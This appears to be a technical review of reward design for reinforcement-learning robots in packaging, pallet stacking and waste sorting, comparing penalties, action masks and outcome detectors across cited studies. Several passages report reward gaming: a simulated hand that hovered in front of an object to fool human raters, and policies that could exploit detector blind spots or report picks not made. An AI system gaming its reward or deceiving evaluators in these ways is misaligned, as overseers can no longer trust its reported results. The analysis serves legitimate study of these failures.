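A bagging machine delivers bags of crisps at an uneven rate, and a second machine packs them into boxes. In *Robotic Packaging Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Drijver, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to control only the speed of the belt that carries the boxes in such a packing machine. They worked with the machine's manufacturer, BluePrint Automation, whose hand-written rules for the belt speed had been in use for several years but lost too many products.

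Two belts run through the machine in the same direction. One carries the products in two lanes at a constant 0.64 metres per second, and normally 120 to 135 products a minute arrive in each lane. The other carries the boxes at a variable speed of 0.096 to 0.82 metres per second. Four delta robots (fast, light pick-and-place robots that hang above the belts) lift the products with suction grippers. Each box takes five products in two layers, with one robot for each layer. The policy does not replace the scheduling program that decides which products go into which box.

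The machine has to meet three requirements:

- At least 99.8% of the products supplied must leave in a box.
- No empty box may leave.
- No partly filled box may leave.

When the supply is steady, constant belt speeds satisfy all three requirements. When it varies, the requirements conflict. If the box belt runs fast, a box is always within reach, so every product gets packed but some boxes leave empty. If it runs slowly, every box is filled but some products go past unpacked. *Robotic Packaging Optimization with Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Data* (Drijver, 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports that the policy alternated between these two failures in early experiments.

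### From the requirements to a reward

Drijver and colleagues first state the task as a constrained problem. The controller chooses the box belt's speed at every step to minimise the number of lost products over the run, subject to five limits:

- lost products ≤ 0.2% of products supplied
- empty boxes = 0
- partly filled boxes = 0
- belt acceleration ≤ the machine's maximum
- belt speed within its permitted range

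The speed range needs no penalty, because the software converts every action into a speed inside it. The reward covers the rest with only three terms:

r = −μ_prod × (lost products) − μ_box × (empty boxes) − ζ × |change in belt speed|

The thesis gives the weights, which the paper omits. The penalty is 1 for a lost product and 10 for an empty box. The speed weight ζ is 1/(4 × 0.724), or about 0.35 per metre per second, so going from the slowest speed to the fastest adds a quarter of the penalty for a lost product.

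The paper drops the 99.8% limit, arguing that it only caps the quantity the policy already minimises, so the policy with the fewest losses will meet it if any policy can. This is true while the ban on empty boxes is a strict constraint. But once empty boxes are given a weight, the policy no longer minimises losses alone, and it might seem that it could lose more than 0.2% of the products to avoid empty boxes.

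If some policy can meet every requirement, the highest-scoring policy will stay within the limit on lost products, but it may ship empty boxes. Suppose a half-hour run supplies 7,000 products, which allows 14 losses, and some policy loses exactly 14 and ships no empty boxes. Ignoring discounting and speed changes, it scores −14. A policy that loses 15 or more scores at most −15, so it can't be the best. But a policy that loses three products and ships one empty box scores −13, which beats the policy that met both requirements.

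If the supply is random, the same argument applies only to the average number of losses, so a single run could still exceed the limit. If the supply drops so sharply that no policy can meet every requirement, the weights alone determine how many products to give up for each box.

The reward also drops the ban on partly filled boxes, because the scheduling program plans complete boxes and never sends out a partly filled one on purpose. But a change of speed while the robots are filling a box can still disrupt the plan. The reward would then be badly wrong, because a box that left with one product in it would incur no penalty, while an empty box would incur a penalty of 10. The thesis says this simplification depends on the planned delay described below. It also depends on the robots following the schedule. On a real machine, a gripper that dropped a bag could leave a gap in a box, and a policy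 that continued learning there would not be penalized for such boxes.

The reward replaced the acceleration limit with the penalty on speed changes, but the two are not equivalent. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second incurs a penalty of 0.07, whether in one jump or twenty small steps. The penalty discourages the belt from repeatedly speeding up and slowing down, but it does not favour a gradual change over the sudden jump that the original limit ruled out. Squaring each change would have made the total penalty for twenty equal steps one-twentieth of the penalty for a single jump. The trained policy stayed within the acceleration limit in every test, although the reward did not require it to.

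All three terms are zero or negative, but a policy can't avoid penalties by ending the episode early, because every training run lasts 1,800 simulated seconds.

### What an empty box is worth

With these weights, an empty box is as bad as losing the contents of two full boxes. If a box will leave empty unless the belt slows down, the policy should slow the belt if that would lose six products, but ship the empty box if it would lose twelve, even though the customer forbids empty boxes. When the outcome is uncertain, a break-even rule like the one for jams applies, and the policy should accept up to a 10% chance of an empty box to save one product.

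The customer's requirements imply a different trade-off. They allow 14 lost products in a half-hour run, so within that limit it is always right to lose 13 products to avoid shipping one empty box. With a weight above 14 on empty boxes, no policy that ships one could score higher than a policy that meets both requirements, again leaving out discounting and speed changes. But the weight needed depends on the period over which the plant counts losses. An eight-hour shift at the same rate allows 224 losses, so the weight would have to be above 224.

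*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes an older food-packaging controller, built by one of the three, that handled such allowances while filling containers with products of varying weight. The average weight over a shift could not fall below the declared weight, no more than a set percentage of containers could fall below it, and none could fall below a lower limit. The controller's state included the time left in the shift, and the average waste and percentage of underweight containers so far, which together showed how much of the allowance remained. It chose new machine settings every few minutes. In simulation, it typically cut waste by a factor of ten, and several US factories later used it.

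Drijver also tried giving the policy the ratio of lost to supplied products and other running counts, but no version with these additions performed as well as the final design. The penalty is the same for every lost product, so a count of earlier losses is of little use to the policy. The final design uses the belt's current and previous speeds, the supply in each lane, and the positions of the nearest unscheduled box and products, all with 30 steps of history.

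### Small penalties over many steps

The penalty for each speed change is tiny compared with the penalty for a lost product, but these penalties add up because the policy sets a new speed every 0.75 seconds, or 2,400 times in half an hour. The thesis compares a policy trained with this penalty and one whose speed changes were penalized only when they exceeded the acceleration limit. Based on the reported average accelerations, the speed-change penalties at the weight ζ would equal the penalty for about 14.5 lost products per half hour under the second policy, and about 1.5 under the first.

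The policy trained with the penalty ran the belt more smoothly and lost few if any extra products. Over 48 simulated half-hour runs, it lost an average of 2.88 products per run and the other policy lost 2.46, a difference that chance could easily explain. Drijver also tried smoothing the other policy's output with a filter after training, but the filtered speeds were still rougher than those of the policy trained with the penalty, and they broke the machine's limits.

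A shaping reward meant to help the learner was less successful. A lost product or empty box produces a penalty only when it leaves the machine, so Drijver added a penalty that grew as an unscheduled product or box approached the exit. This made no clear difference to losses, but the average acceleration more than tripled. The added term was not potential-based, and Drijver suggests that it may have changed which policy was best. With distances in metres, as the thesis lists them, the term would also penalise a waiting box by about 5 to 10 at every step, far more than the penalty for any change of belt speed.

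### The belt that kept a constant speed

The policy's job was to vary the speed of the box belt, but in the first experiments it kept the speed constant. It did so because speed changes disrupted the scheduling program. Every 0.15 seconds, this program plans another box, assuming the belt will keep its present speed. When the speed changes, the planned boxes arrive at the wrong time, so the program has to discard its plans and start again. By then, some products have travelled past the stretch of belt where it normally schedules them, and most of these are lost. If the speed changed at every decision, no plan would last long enough for the robots to carry it out.

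A constant speed lost products whenever the supply varied, but changing the speed lost more. Drijver concludes that keeping it constant was the best choice available, so the policy was not exploiting a loophole in the reward. Removing the penalty for speed changes would not have stopped those changes from ruining the schedule, though someone who saw only the constant speed might have blamed the penalty. A larger weight on empty boxes might have made the policy slow the belt, which would have lost even more products.

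The designers instead added a *planned delay* of 12 seconds between the policy's choice of a speed and the command to the belt, on top of the 1.2 seconds that the machine takes to respond. The last opportunity to pick up a product comes about 12.2 seconds after the program schedules the pick, so picks that are already scheduled finish before a newly chosen speed takes effect. The program also has the upcoming speeds available when it plans each box. With this delay, the policy began to vary the speed usefully.

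A 13-second delay would normally make learning harder, because the policy would be acting on outdated information about the belts. The designers therefore give it a forecast, calculated from the schedule, of the belts' state when its action will take effect. They compare this to the Smith predictor, a 1957 method for controlling processes that respond late. But if the forecast is wrong, the policy cannot correct the belt speed for 13 seconds.

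### How well it worked

Training took about nine hours on 16 parallel simulators, which together covered some 142 days of machine operation. For validation, Drijver and colleagues used the simulator to replay product arrivals recorded on a real machine, in seven scenarios totalling 75.5 minutes. They did not run the policy on a physical machine.

| Average over the seven scenarios | Learned policy | Existing rules |
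|---|---|---|
| Products packed | 99.94% | 99.31% |
| Lost products | 1.28 | 19.00 |
| Boxes correctly filled | 100% | 100% |
| Belt acceleration (m/s²) | 0.0032 | 0.0186 |

In total, the policy lost nine products out of about 19,500, and the existing rules lost 133. The rules missed the 99.8% requirement and exceeded the acceleration limit in every scenario. They tended to speed the belt up and then brake hard when a box was about to leave unfilled, but by then some products were already out of reach. The policy slowed the belt slightly as soon as the supply began to fall. In one stretch of the recordings, it lost no products while the rules lost 30.

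The differences are large, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from learning. The scheduling program received the policy's speeds in advance, while the existing rules relied on rescheduling. It would have been useful to also test a simple rule that followed the average supply with the same planned delay.

The recordings also left out some of the hardest conditions, because Drijver removed start-ups and stoppages, when the supply fell below 75 products a minute. The remaining supply ranged from 115 to 140 products a minute per lane, only slightly wider than the training range. No empty boxes left the machine, but the test included only about 3,900 boxes. If one box in 1,300 left empty in the long run, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in a test of that size. The 48 simulated half-hours are stronger evidence, with no empty boxes among some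 68,000, but they used artificial supply patterns like those in training. Drijver says that neither the method nor the existing rules give a formal guarantee.

### Parcels, baggage and jams

A later sorting system did run on real equipment. Roveda, Maccarini and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Parcels Sorting Through Reinforcement Learning for Intralogistics*, trained a policy for a conveyor module made of 25 small drives, each with its own speed and direction. Parcels arrive in bunches and have to leave with a gap between each one and the next. The reward looks at the K parcels in a one-metre zone after the module and scores each gap d between neighbours, in metres, as

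min(10K × arctan(d) + K, 6)

An overlap counts as a negative gap. The reward for the step is the lowest of these scores, so a large gap in one place cannot make up for an overlap elsewhere. If all the gaps are positive and the zone holds at least three parcels, the reward increases by 20.

With three parcels, a gap of 10 centimetres scores about 6, touching parcels score 3, and an overlap of 10 centimetres scores about 0. The bonus matters much more, since turning a tiny overlap into a tiny gap raises the reward from about 3 to about 23, while widening that gap to 10 centimetres adds only another 3. The three-parcel condition prevents a policy from collecting the bonus by letting parcels through one at a time. Roveda and colleagues found the formula by trial and error in simulation.

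They put two such modules in a row, each with its own trained policy. At 6,000 parcels an hour, the system separated about 97% correctly in simulation and 96.5% on the real equipment, which leaves about 210 errors an hour. Accuracy fell to 94% when they mixed in envelopes, which were not used in training and grip the drives poorly.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (Li, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Amazon on a policy that limits how fast labelling machines release packages onto the conveyors, because too many packages downstream trigger controls that slow or stop the belts. The reward combines the share of packed packages still waiting for a label with downstream congestion, using two weights that sum to 1. Training was stable with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 on the waiting packages, but less so at 0.5 or above. The team therefore favoured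 a higher weight on congestion, which also matched its view that downstream congestion does more harm. Stability in training is weak evidence for this choice, since it does not measure how much either problem harms the warehouse.

Li and colleagues trained and tested their policies entirely on past records. They estimated with one method that the best policy would raise the long-term return by 23%, and with another that its immediate reward would fall by 114% on average, with results for five training runs ranging from a 17% rise to a 226% fall. The paper attributes the fall to the policy giving up immediate reward for later gains. At the paper's example discount factor of 0.6, the first 15-minute step carries 40% of the total weight, so the later gains would have to be substantial. Only a live trial could show whether they would occur.

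*The reinforcement learning-based multi-agent cooperative approach for the adaptive speed regulation* (2020) adds learning to a working controller on a metal-processing line. A conventional calculation sets the highest speed it can without breaking any limits, and a learned policy adds a correction. The policy earns reward for the extra speed. If it breaks a limit, it receives a penalty and the run ends. Designers can also add a term for how close it comes to the limits. If the policy adds nothing, the existing controller still sets the speed, so doing nothing is much safer here than on the packaging line.

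Baggage-handling systems often have to avoid *deadlocks*, in which carriers block one another and none can move. Sørensen, Nielsen and Karstoft (2020) trained a single policy to route all the baggage carriers in three simulated airport systems. The policy kept deadlocks down at higher loads than methods that send each carrier along the shortest path, including one with a simple deadlock-avoidance rule. Training across a wide range of loads helped it cope with heavy congestion.

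Unloading parcels from a container raises a similar problem, because the order of removal matters. In *Container Unloading via Reinforcement Learning*, Rüdiger, Schenke and Weber (2026) trained a policy to choose the next parcel, using an action mask. In simulation it succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random choices.

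## Stacking boxes without collapse

A robot stacking boxes on a pallet receives them from a conveyor in an order it can't control, and it has to place each one with little or no knowledge of what comes next. Researchers call this *online bin packing*. A designer can discourage bad placements with a failure penalty or forbid them with an action mask, and one team has tried both on the same task.

In *Online 3D Bin Packing with Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, She and colleagues (2020) simulated a cubic bin whose floor is a 10 by 10 grid of squares. The state consists of the height of the stack on each square and the length, width and height of the next box. The policy chooses the square for the box's front left corner.

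Each stable placement earns a reward of 10 times the fraction of the bin that the box fills. The largest boxes fill an eighth of the bin and earn 1.25, and a full bin would earn 10 in total. Rewards are not discounted, and the episode ends when there is nowhere to place the next box.

Whether a box stays put depends on its centre of mass, which the robot normally doesn't know. The team therefore used a deliberately strict rule. A placement counts as stable if the surface below supports

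- more than 60% of the box's base and all four corners,
- more than 80% of the base and three corners, or
- more than 95% of the base.

Applying this rule to every square gives the mask, a grid that marks each square as allowed or forbidden for the current box. During training, part of the policy's neural network learns to predict this mask, using the rule's results as the correct answers. The program then multiplies the probability of every square that the predicted mask forbids by 0.001, because training converged better with this factor than with zero. A separate term in the training objective pushes down the total probability of the forbidden squares, so the policy also learns to avoid them by itself.

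One test used boxes made by dividing up the bin's full volume, so a perfect packing always existed. The complete method filled 66.9% of the bin. When the network still predicted the mask but the program did not apply it to the policy's choices, the figure fell to 27.9%.

### A penalty instead of a mask

For comparison, Zhao and his co-authors trained a policy without the mask. A stable placement earned the same reward as before, while an unstable one earned −1 and ended the episode. The masked policy filled much more of the bin on their learning curves, though they don't quantify the difference. They report that 99.5% of the masked policy's placements satisfied the rule, and that the penalised policy still made unstable placements "every now and then" in testing.

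A larger penalty would probably not have fixed this. When an unstable placement ends the episode, the policy already loses the reward for every box it has yet to place. Halfway through a bin that would have ended up two-thirds full, this loss is about 3.3 points, on top of the −1 penalty. Stability in this simulator also involves no chance, since the rule depends only on the heights and the box. Any stable placement earns a reward and lets the episode continue, so it is better than every unstable one even without a penalty.

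The reward therefore ranked the placements correctly, and the mistakes must have come from imperfect learning. A penalty changes the policy only through training examples. It makes the policy less likely to repeat a bad placement in a similar stack, but testing soon produces stacks unlike any in training. As mistakes become rarer, training also provides fewer examples of them. A mask calculated from the rule applies to every stack, including unfamiliar ones.

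Small error rates add up over a pallet. Suppose a trained policy assigns a 1% probability to a bad placement at each of 50 steps, and any bad placement brings down the stack. The chance of finishing is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so about 39% of runs collapse. For fewer than one run in 100 to collapse, the probability per step would have to be below about 0.02%, or one placement in 5,000. Always choosing the most probable square prevents these collapses only if that square is never a bad one.

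The masked policy followed the rule in 99.5% of placements, but with 17 or 18 boxes to a bin, about 8% of bins would still contain a placement that broke it, if the errors were independent. Many of those boxes would probably have stayed put anyway, because the rule is strict.

### Taking the mask away after training

The packing comparison lacks numbers, but *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) provides them for a strategy game. Huang and Ontañón trained policies to collect resources on maps of four sizes. Most possible commands in the game are invalid, for example because they address an empty square. A random choice of unit is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35% on the largest.

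Their policy gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the score of an invalid action with a huge negative number, such as −100 million. If four actions have a probability of 25% each and the mask removes one, the other three rise to 33%. These are the average rewards per episode:

| Map size | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 1 | Mask | Mask removed after training |
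|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

A small penalty worked as well as the mask on the smallest map, where the policy could find valid commands by chance fairly often. On the larger maps, the policy trained with the penalty rarely found the reward. With a penalty of 1 on the smallest map, the policy stopped issuing invalid commands but collected nothing, much like the packing robot that doesn't move.

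The last column matters most for a plant. On the largest map, a policy trained with the mask made about 150 invalid selections per episode once the mask was removed, in episodes of at most 200 steps. Training never corrects the score of a masked action, so the policy doesn't learn that the action is bad. A plant that trains a policy with such a mask has to keep using the mask afterwards. The bin-packing policy is partly an exception because of the extra training term for forbidden squares. Zhao and colleagues report that this policy still works well with the mask switched off.

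### When the stability model is wrong

A mask can also forbid good placements. A follow-up paper, *Learning Practically Feasible Policies for Online 3D Bin Packing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), replaced the support rule with a calculation that traces each box's weight down through the boxes beneath it and checks that they all stay balanced. The policy filled 58.3% of the bin under the old rule, with no unstable placements, and 71.3% with the new calculation, whose stability estimates were 99.9% accurate.

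They also tried checking only the new box, which filled less of the bin (66.3%) and was less accurate (93.7%), because a box can sit securely on another and still tip the lower one over. For real robots, they suggest running a slower, more exact check in parallel to catch the remaining 0.1% of errors.

These tests all treat boxes as rigid. In a warehouse, a fully supported heavy box can still crush a soft one beneath it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference*, therefore trained a mask model on the results of a physics simulator. Their boxes come in two soft, light types and two hard, heavy ones, and the robot can choose among five waiting boxes. After the policy picks a box, a position and an orientation, the mask model predicts where that box would be stable, and the program moves the chosen position to the nearest stable point.

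The mask starts random and is trained alongside the policy. The program saves every situation in which a stack fails and a tenth of the ordinary ones. Parallel simulators then rebuild each saved stack and try the box in every position, apart from a few obvious cases, adding small random errors in position and angle to imitate a real robot. The reward is the box's share of the available volume if the stack holds and zero if it doesn't, so a collapse carries no penalty beyond ending the episode.

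| Mask | Space filled | Runs ending in instability | Runs placing all 40 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the simulator | 68% | 1% | 65% |
| Support rule from 2020 | 26% | 95% | 0% |
| None | 18% | 100% | 0% |

The 40 boxes together would fill only 69% of the space, so the learned mask came close to the maximum. The support rule did badly because it does not account for weight or softness. On a real arm, the learned system placed all nine boxes of a smaller set and filled 70% of the space. With the support rule, the robot put a heavy, hard box on a soft one after five placements. The robot got each box's density and softness from tags, and a warehouse may not have that information.

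Shi and Fey (2026), in *SHORE*, retested this learned mask on a harder set of 60 boxes in 12 shapes, where a box's weight can't be inferred from its shape. Instability ended 99% of runs, after about 16 boxes. They caution that the comparison does not isolate the mask as the cause, since the older method also had a different network and couldn't rotate boxes. Training time may matter too, because Shi and Fey evaluated every method after a million steps, while the mask in the original experiment took about two million to level off. Even on the original four box types, the older method filled only 49.5% of the space in their test.

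Their own method uses a hard mask only to rule out placements that don't fit or lack basic support. A second network estimates the probability that the stack will hold, and the program multiplies the expected return of each placement by this probability. It also uses the estimate to make unstable placements less likely to be chosen. The program can therefore choose a large box with a slight risk of collapse over a small box with none, which a hard mask on stability would not allow.

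On the harder set, this policy filled 73.4% of the space, and 53% of its runs ended in instability. A policy with the same choices but no stability estimate, trained with a different algorithm, filled 71.5% and failed in 61% of runs. When Shi and Fey removed the estimate from their own learner, it took longer to train but eventually filled about as much space. The estimate seems mainly to speed up learning and reduce collapses.

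The 53% is a real case of small risks adding up, since only 1.03% of individual placements failed. At a constant 1.03%, even all 60 placements would bring down only 46% of stacks, so the failures probably cluster near the end, when the stack is tall. (A "failure" here means that some box moved too far. In one pictured run, the stack was still standing.)

The reward does little to discourage risky placements at that point. A collapse earns zero for the current box and loses the boxes still to come, but the policy keeps its reward for everything already in the stack. Suppose the bin is 70% full and the last box would add 2%. Any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If a collapse also cancelled the 70%, the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 70/72, or about 97%. The policy would then need an action for declaring the pallet finished. It currently has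 no such action and must keep placing boxes for as long as the geometric mask allows any placement.

### Results on real robots

A hard mask sometimes leaves no allowed placement, which ends the episode in most of these systems. *Online 3D Bin Packing with Fast Stability Validation and Stable Rearrangement Planning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that can instead take boxes out and repack them. Its stability test doesn't need the boxes' weights and allows for a centre of gravity that is somewhat off-centre. However, the test assumes that a properly supported surface can bear any load, which isn't true of soft boxes.

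In simulation, rearranging raised the space filled from 73.6% to 80.5%. A real arm packed 16 boxes in 24 operations and filled 71.2% of the space. To avoid collisions, the planner treats each packed box as slightly larger than it is, so it can count a gap as support. To prevent this, the team discards any position where shrinking the new box slightly would change the height of the supporting surface.

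The strongest evidence comes from *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot in a working warehouse stacked boxes of up to 30 kg on pallets without side walls. Vehicles or workers then moved the pallets, so a stack that was stable at rest could still fall over in transit. The policy had trained with a static stability check. Before each real placement, a simulator shook the proposed stack with random sequences of shifts and turns, and the robot rejected the placement if any sequence caused a collapse. The cooling plants described later filter actions by predicted limits in a similar way.

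The team transported 20 stacks for each version of the check. With the static check alone, 55% survived. Adding simulated disturbance sequences for each placement raised survival to 70% with one sequence, 85% with two, 95% with four and 100% with eight. The team considered using the simulation result as a training reward instead, which would have saved time on the robot. They decided against it because changing the simulated scenes during training is slow, and because limits enforced only in training still allowed an occasional unstable placement in the 2020 work.

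The simulator uses default physical settings and treats boxes as rigid, and the team acknowledges that it may also be wrong, rejecting good placements or accepting bad ones. In production, the robot stacked 6,891 boxes on 363 pallets, at ten seconds per box, and filled 57.4% of the space. No stack collapsed in transport. A true collapse rate above about 0.8% is therefore unlikely, since at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of no collapses in 363 pallets.

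## Robots that pick, throw and sort

A collapsed stack is easy to see, but an item in the wrong bin may go unnoticed until someone empties the bin. A penalty has no effect on failures that go undetected, so the designer of a sorting robot has to decide how to detect drops and wrong placements as well as how much reward to subtract for them.

Detecting whether an object was sorted correctly is easy in a simulator, because the program records what each object is and where it ends up. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that sorts six objects from a central table onto two side tables, one for each class of object. Each of the first five correct placements gives a reward of 0.4, and the sixth gives 1. A wrong placement gives −1 and ends the episode. The task takes at least 18 steps, and each step after the 18th gives −0.01.

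Without discounting, a perfect run returns 5 × 0.4 + 1 = 3. A run with an error on the last object returns 2 − 1 = 1, which is more than the 0 for leaving everything on the table for 18 steps. The return stays positive if the error comes on the fourth object or later. That may be fine for parcels, but not for waste, where one battery can set fire to a bale of paper.

These rewards also favour guessing when the arm is holding the last object. Cruz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so the total discounted penalty for waiting for ever is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If the arm would place the object correctly with probability p, placing it is worth about p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is better than waiting when p is above about 45%, so an arm that can't distinguish the two classes should pick a table at random.

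### When the detector is wrong

A simulator provides the outcome of each action directly, but a real plant has to measure it. Suppose the packing robot earns 1 for a placement and −9 for a drop, but its detector misses 20% of drops and counts them as placements. A drop then earns an average of −0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and the success probability at which an attempt breaks even falls from 90% to 87.5%. Raising the drop penalty to 11.5 would bring it back to 90%.

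A larger penalty for drops works only if the detector misses drops at random. More often it misses a particular kind, such as items that fall behind the box. Each of those drops earns +1 and is never penalised, however large the penalty. Training will then favour dropping items behind the box if that is easier than putting them in.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the detector reports a fraction f of correct placements as failures, and the penalty is c, a correct placement earns an average of

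1 − f(1 + c)

With the earlier jam penalty of 150 and a false alarm rate of 1%, this comes to −0.51, so even a robot that never failed would get more reward by standing still.

### Throwing scrap metal

In *Reinforcement Learning to Improve Delta Robot Throws for Sorting Scrap Metal*, Louette, Lambrechts and colleagues (2024) trained delta robots to throw pieces of metal into bins instead of carrying them there. The policy makes one decision per throw. It receives the positions of the piece and the bin, and chooses the arm's speed, where the gripper starts to open and where the arm stops.

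The team wanted to avoid choosing a weight between speed and accuracy, so it expressed both in seconds. If a throw takes time t, and ordinary pick-and-place would take time b for the same piece and bin, the reward is

- b − t if the piece lands in the bin
- −t if it misses

A small neural network, trained on simulated placements, estimates b. Carrying a piece to a distant bin takes longer, so a successful throw to that bin earns a larger reward. This makes the policy less likely to neglect difficult throws.

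At a success rate p, the average reward for throwing is roughly pb − t, where t is the time a throw takes and b is the time placing takes. Throwing therefore beats placing when p is greater than t/b. In simulation, the highest-scoring policy took 107 milliseconds per throw, compared with 180 for placing, so it needed a success rate above 59%, and it achieved 89%.

On a real robot, the same policy hit the bin with 62 of 75 throws (83%), while pick-and-place succeeded every time. A throw took 332 milliseconds, 48 milliseconds (13%) less than placing. Louette and colleagues count the time saved as an advantage for throwing, but at these speeds throwing must succeed about 87% of the time (332/380) to deliver as many objects as placing in the same time. By the paper's own reward, throwing scored an average of about −18 milliseconds, slightly worse than placing. With only 75 throws, the difference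 could be due to chance.

The reward also includes no penalty for a miss, so the policy loses only the time spent on the attempt. The bins stand in a row and have narrow openings, so a missed piece might well land in the neighbouring bin and contaminate it, but the reward would be the same as if the piece had landed on the floor.

Louette and colleagues also report that the policy was very sensitive to errors in the recorded position of the bin and did not account for how one throw affects the arm's starting position for the next. They chose not to train it on the real robot so that other plants could copy the method without extra sensors, but this meant the policy could not learn from its real misses.

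### Feedback from a second conveyor

An older waste-sorting system learned from real results. *Classifying and sorting cluttered piles of unknown objects with robots* (Kujala, Lukka and Holopainen, 2016) describes an experiment at ZenRobotics, a Finnish company whose robots had been sorting metal, wood, stone and concrete at waste plants since 2014. The robot took painted objects from a dense pile and threw them onto a second conveyor. A camera photographed what landed there, and a program counted the pixels of each colour. This was much easier than recognising objects in the pile, because the second conveyor was otherwise empty.

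The system used these results to predict what each possible grasp would pick up. It multiplied the expected amount of the target colour by a purity score, which strongly favoured an expected purity above 80%, and chose the grasp with the highest result. When red was the target, picking up two red objects therefore scored higher than picking up one, but picking up a red and a blue together scored poorly. Over four hours and 1,743 picks, the robot learned to sort the pile by colour.

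The second conveyor revealed errors that a sensor in the gripper would have missed, such as a blue object that came up along with a red one. But one blue object flew past outside the camera's view, so the system did not record it. Kujala and colleagues also warn that such a system might learn to exploit flaws in its feedback, for example by throwing several objects so that one of the right class hides the others, though they did not see this happen. They suggest preventing it by photographing objects in flight or having the robot spread them out.

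Another weakness is that the program measured purity in pixels, while the paper defines a plant's purity by weight. The objects ranged from plastic under 100 grams to concrete over 4 kilograms, so a broad piece of plastic could count for more than a lump of concrete many times heavier.

### Grasping and sorting on a large scale

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a grasping policy at Google on 580,000 attempts, which seven robot arms made over about 800 robot hours. The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of the episode, and 0 otherwise. Each earlier step gave a reward of −0.05, and an episode could last at most 20 steps.

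To check a grasp, the system moved the arm out of the camera's view and photographed the bin. The arm then dropped anything it held into the bin, and the system took a second photograph. If the two photographs differed by more than a threshold, the system counted the grasp as a success.

The final policy succeeded on 96% of about 700 attempts with new objects. Kalashnikov and colleagues examined the 28 recorded failures and found that three were really successes, so about 0.4% of real successes were recorded as failures. Such errors do little harm when a failure earns 0, but with a failure penalty of 150 they would reduce the average reward for a real success from 1 to about 0.34. The researchers describe no similar check of the recorded successes. False successes would do more damage, because training would reinforce the failed attempts.

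In one comparison on the real robots, the penalty for each step raised the success rate from 53% to 63% at a discount factor of 0.9. Lowering the discount factor to 0.7, another way to encourage speed, cut the rate to 28%. At 0.7, a reward ten steps away counts for only 3% of its value, which probably made the learning signal too weak.

The step penalty can also train the policy to abandon difficult grasps, because the policy can end the episode itself. If a grasp needs eight more steps and the discount factor is 0.9, continuing has a higher expected return than stopping at once only if the chance of success is above 66%. The follow-up *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) used a step penalty of 0.01, which lowers this threshold to 13%.

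*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) used a later version of the same method to sort office waste with 23 mobile robots at 30 waste stations, each with bins for recycling, compost and landfill. A robot earned a reward of 1 if it moved a misplaced object to the correct bin and ended the episode, and 0 otherwise. People labelled the results from images, as with the box-folding robot described later.

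The reward depended on where the object came from as well as where it landed. Otherwise a robot could have earned a reward of 1 by lifting a correctly sorted can and putting it back. The object's origin was no longer visible at the end of the episode, so the policy needed memory. Without it, the policy sorted 70% of misplaced objects in tests, compared with 84% for the full system.

Moving a correctly sorted can into the wrong bin also earned 0, the same as doing nothing. The robot therefore had no incentive to leave a doubtful object alone, even if moving it would make the bins dirtier. The team's field measurements did capture such mistakes, because they compared the weight of misplaced waste before and after the robots sorted. That weight fell by 39% in the busiest deployment and by 52% and 53% in two quieter ones. The robots were handling office workers' real waste, with some bins overflowing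 and some items too large to grip.

### Picking from totes

Humanoid, a company that builds robots for factories and warehouses, reported in June 2026 on training its two-armed robots directly on real hardware. The policies in Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* start by imitating human demonstrations, then practise with a binary reward for success, minus a penalty for easily detected errors such as a failed grasp. Humanoid adds no per-step penalty, because discounting already favours faster success.

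If the force at the wrist exceeds a safe limit, the robot stops, retracts its arm and ends the episode. The policy then loses the rewards it could still have earned, which deters excessive force as long as those rewards are positive on average.

In one task, the robot takes a bottle from a cluttered tote (an open storage box) and hands it to a person. Three days of practice raised the success rate from 80% to 98%. The failures include runs where the robot reported a pick it had not made. In another task, feeding bearing rings to a machine, output rose from 291 to 412 rings an hour even though a third of grasp attempts still failed. A failed grasp there mainly wasted time, because the robot could try again.

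### The hand that only appeared to grasp

A person watching a video can also mistake a failure for a success. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to their choices, and the policy trained on that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method in full.

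In one task, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on video. A single camera gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. If people prefer clips of the false grasp, the reward fitted to their preferences becomes high for that position, and training moves the policy towards it without any intent to deceive.

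OpenAI dealt with this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The before-and-after photographs in QT-Opt would also have revealed the false grasp, because opening an empty hand leaves the bin unchanged.

### When a model judges the video

Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, list three ways to judge whether a robot has followed an instruction: a person, a model that reads images and text, or a set of fixed conditions. Such a model can score thousands of runs without anyone writing a new detector. But *Robometer* (2026), which introduced one of these models, reports that another, RoboReward, often gave full marks when the robot handled the wrong object in a cluttered scene.

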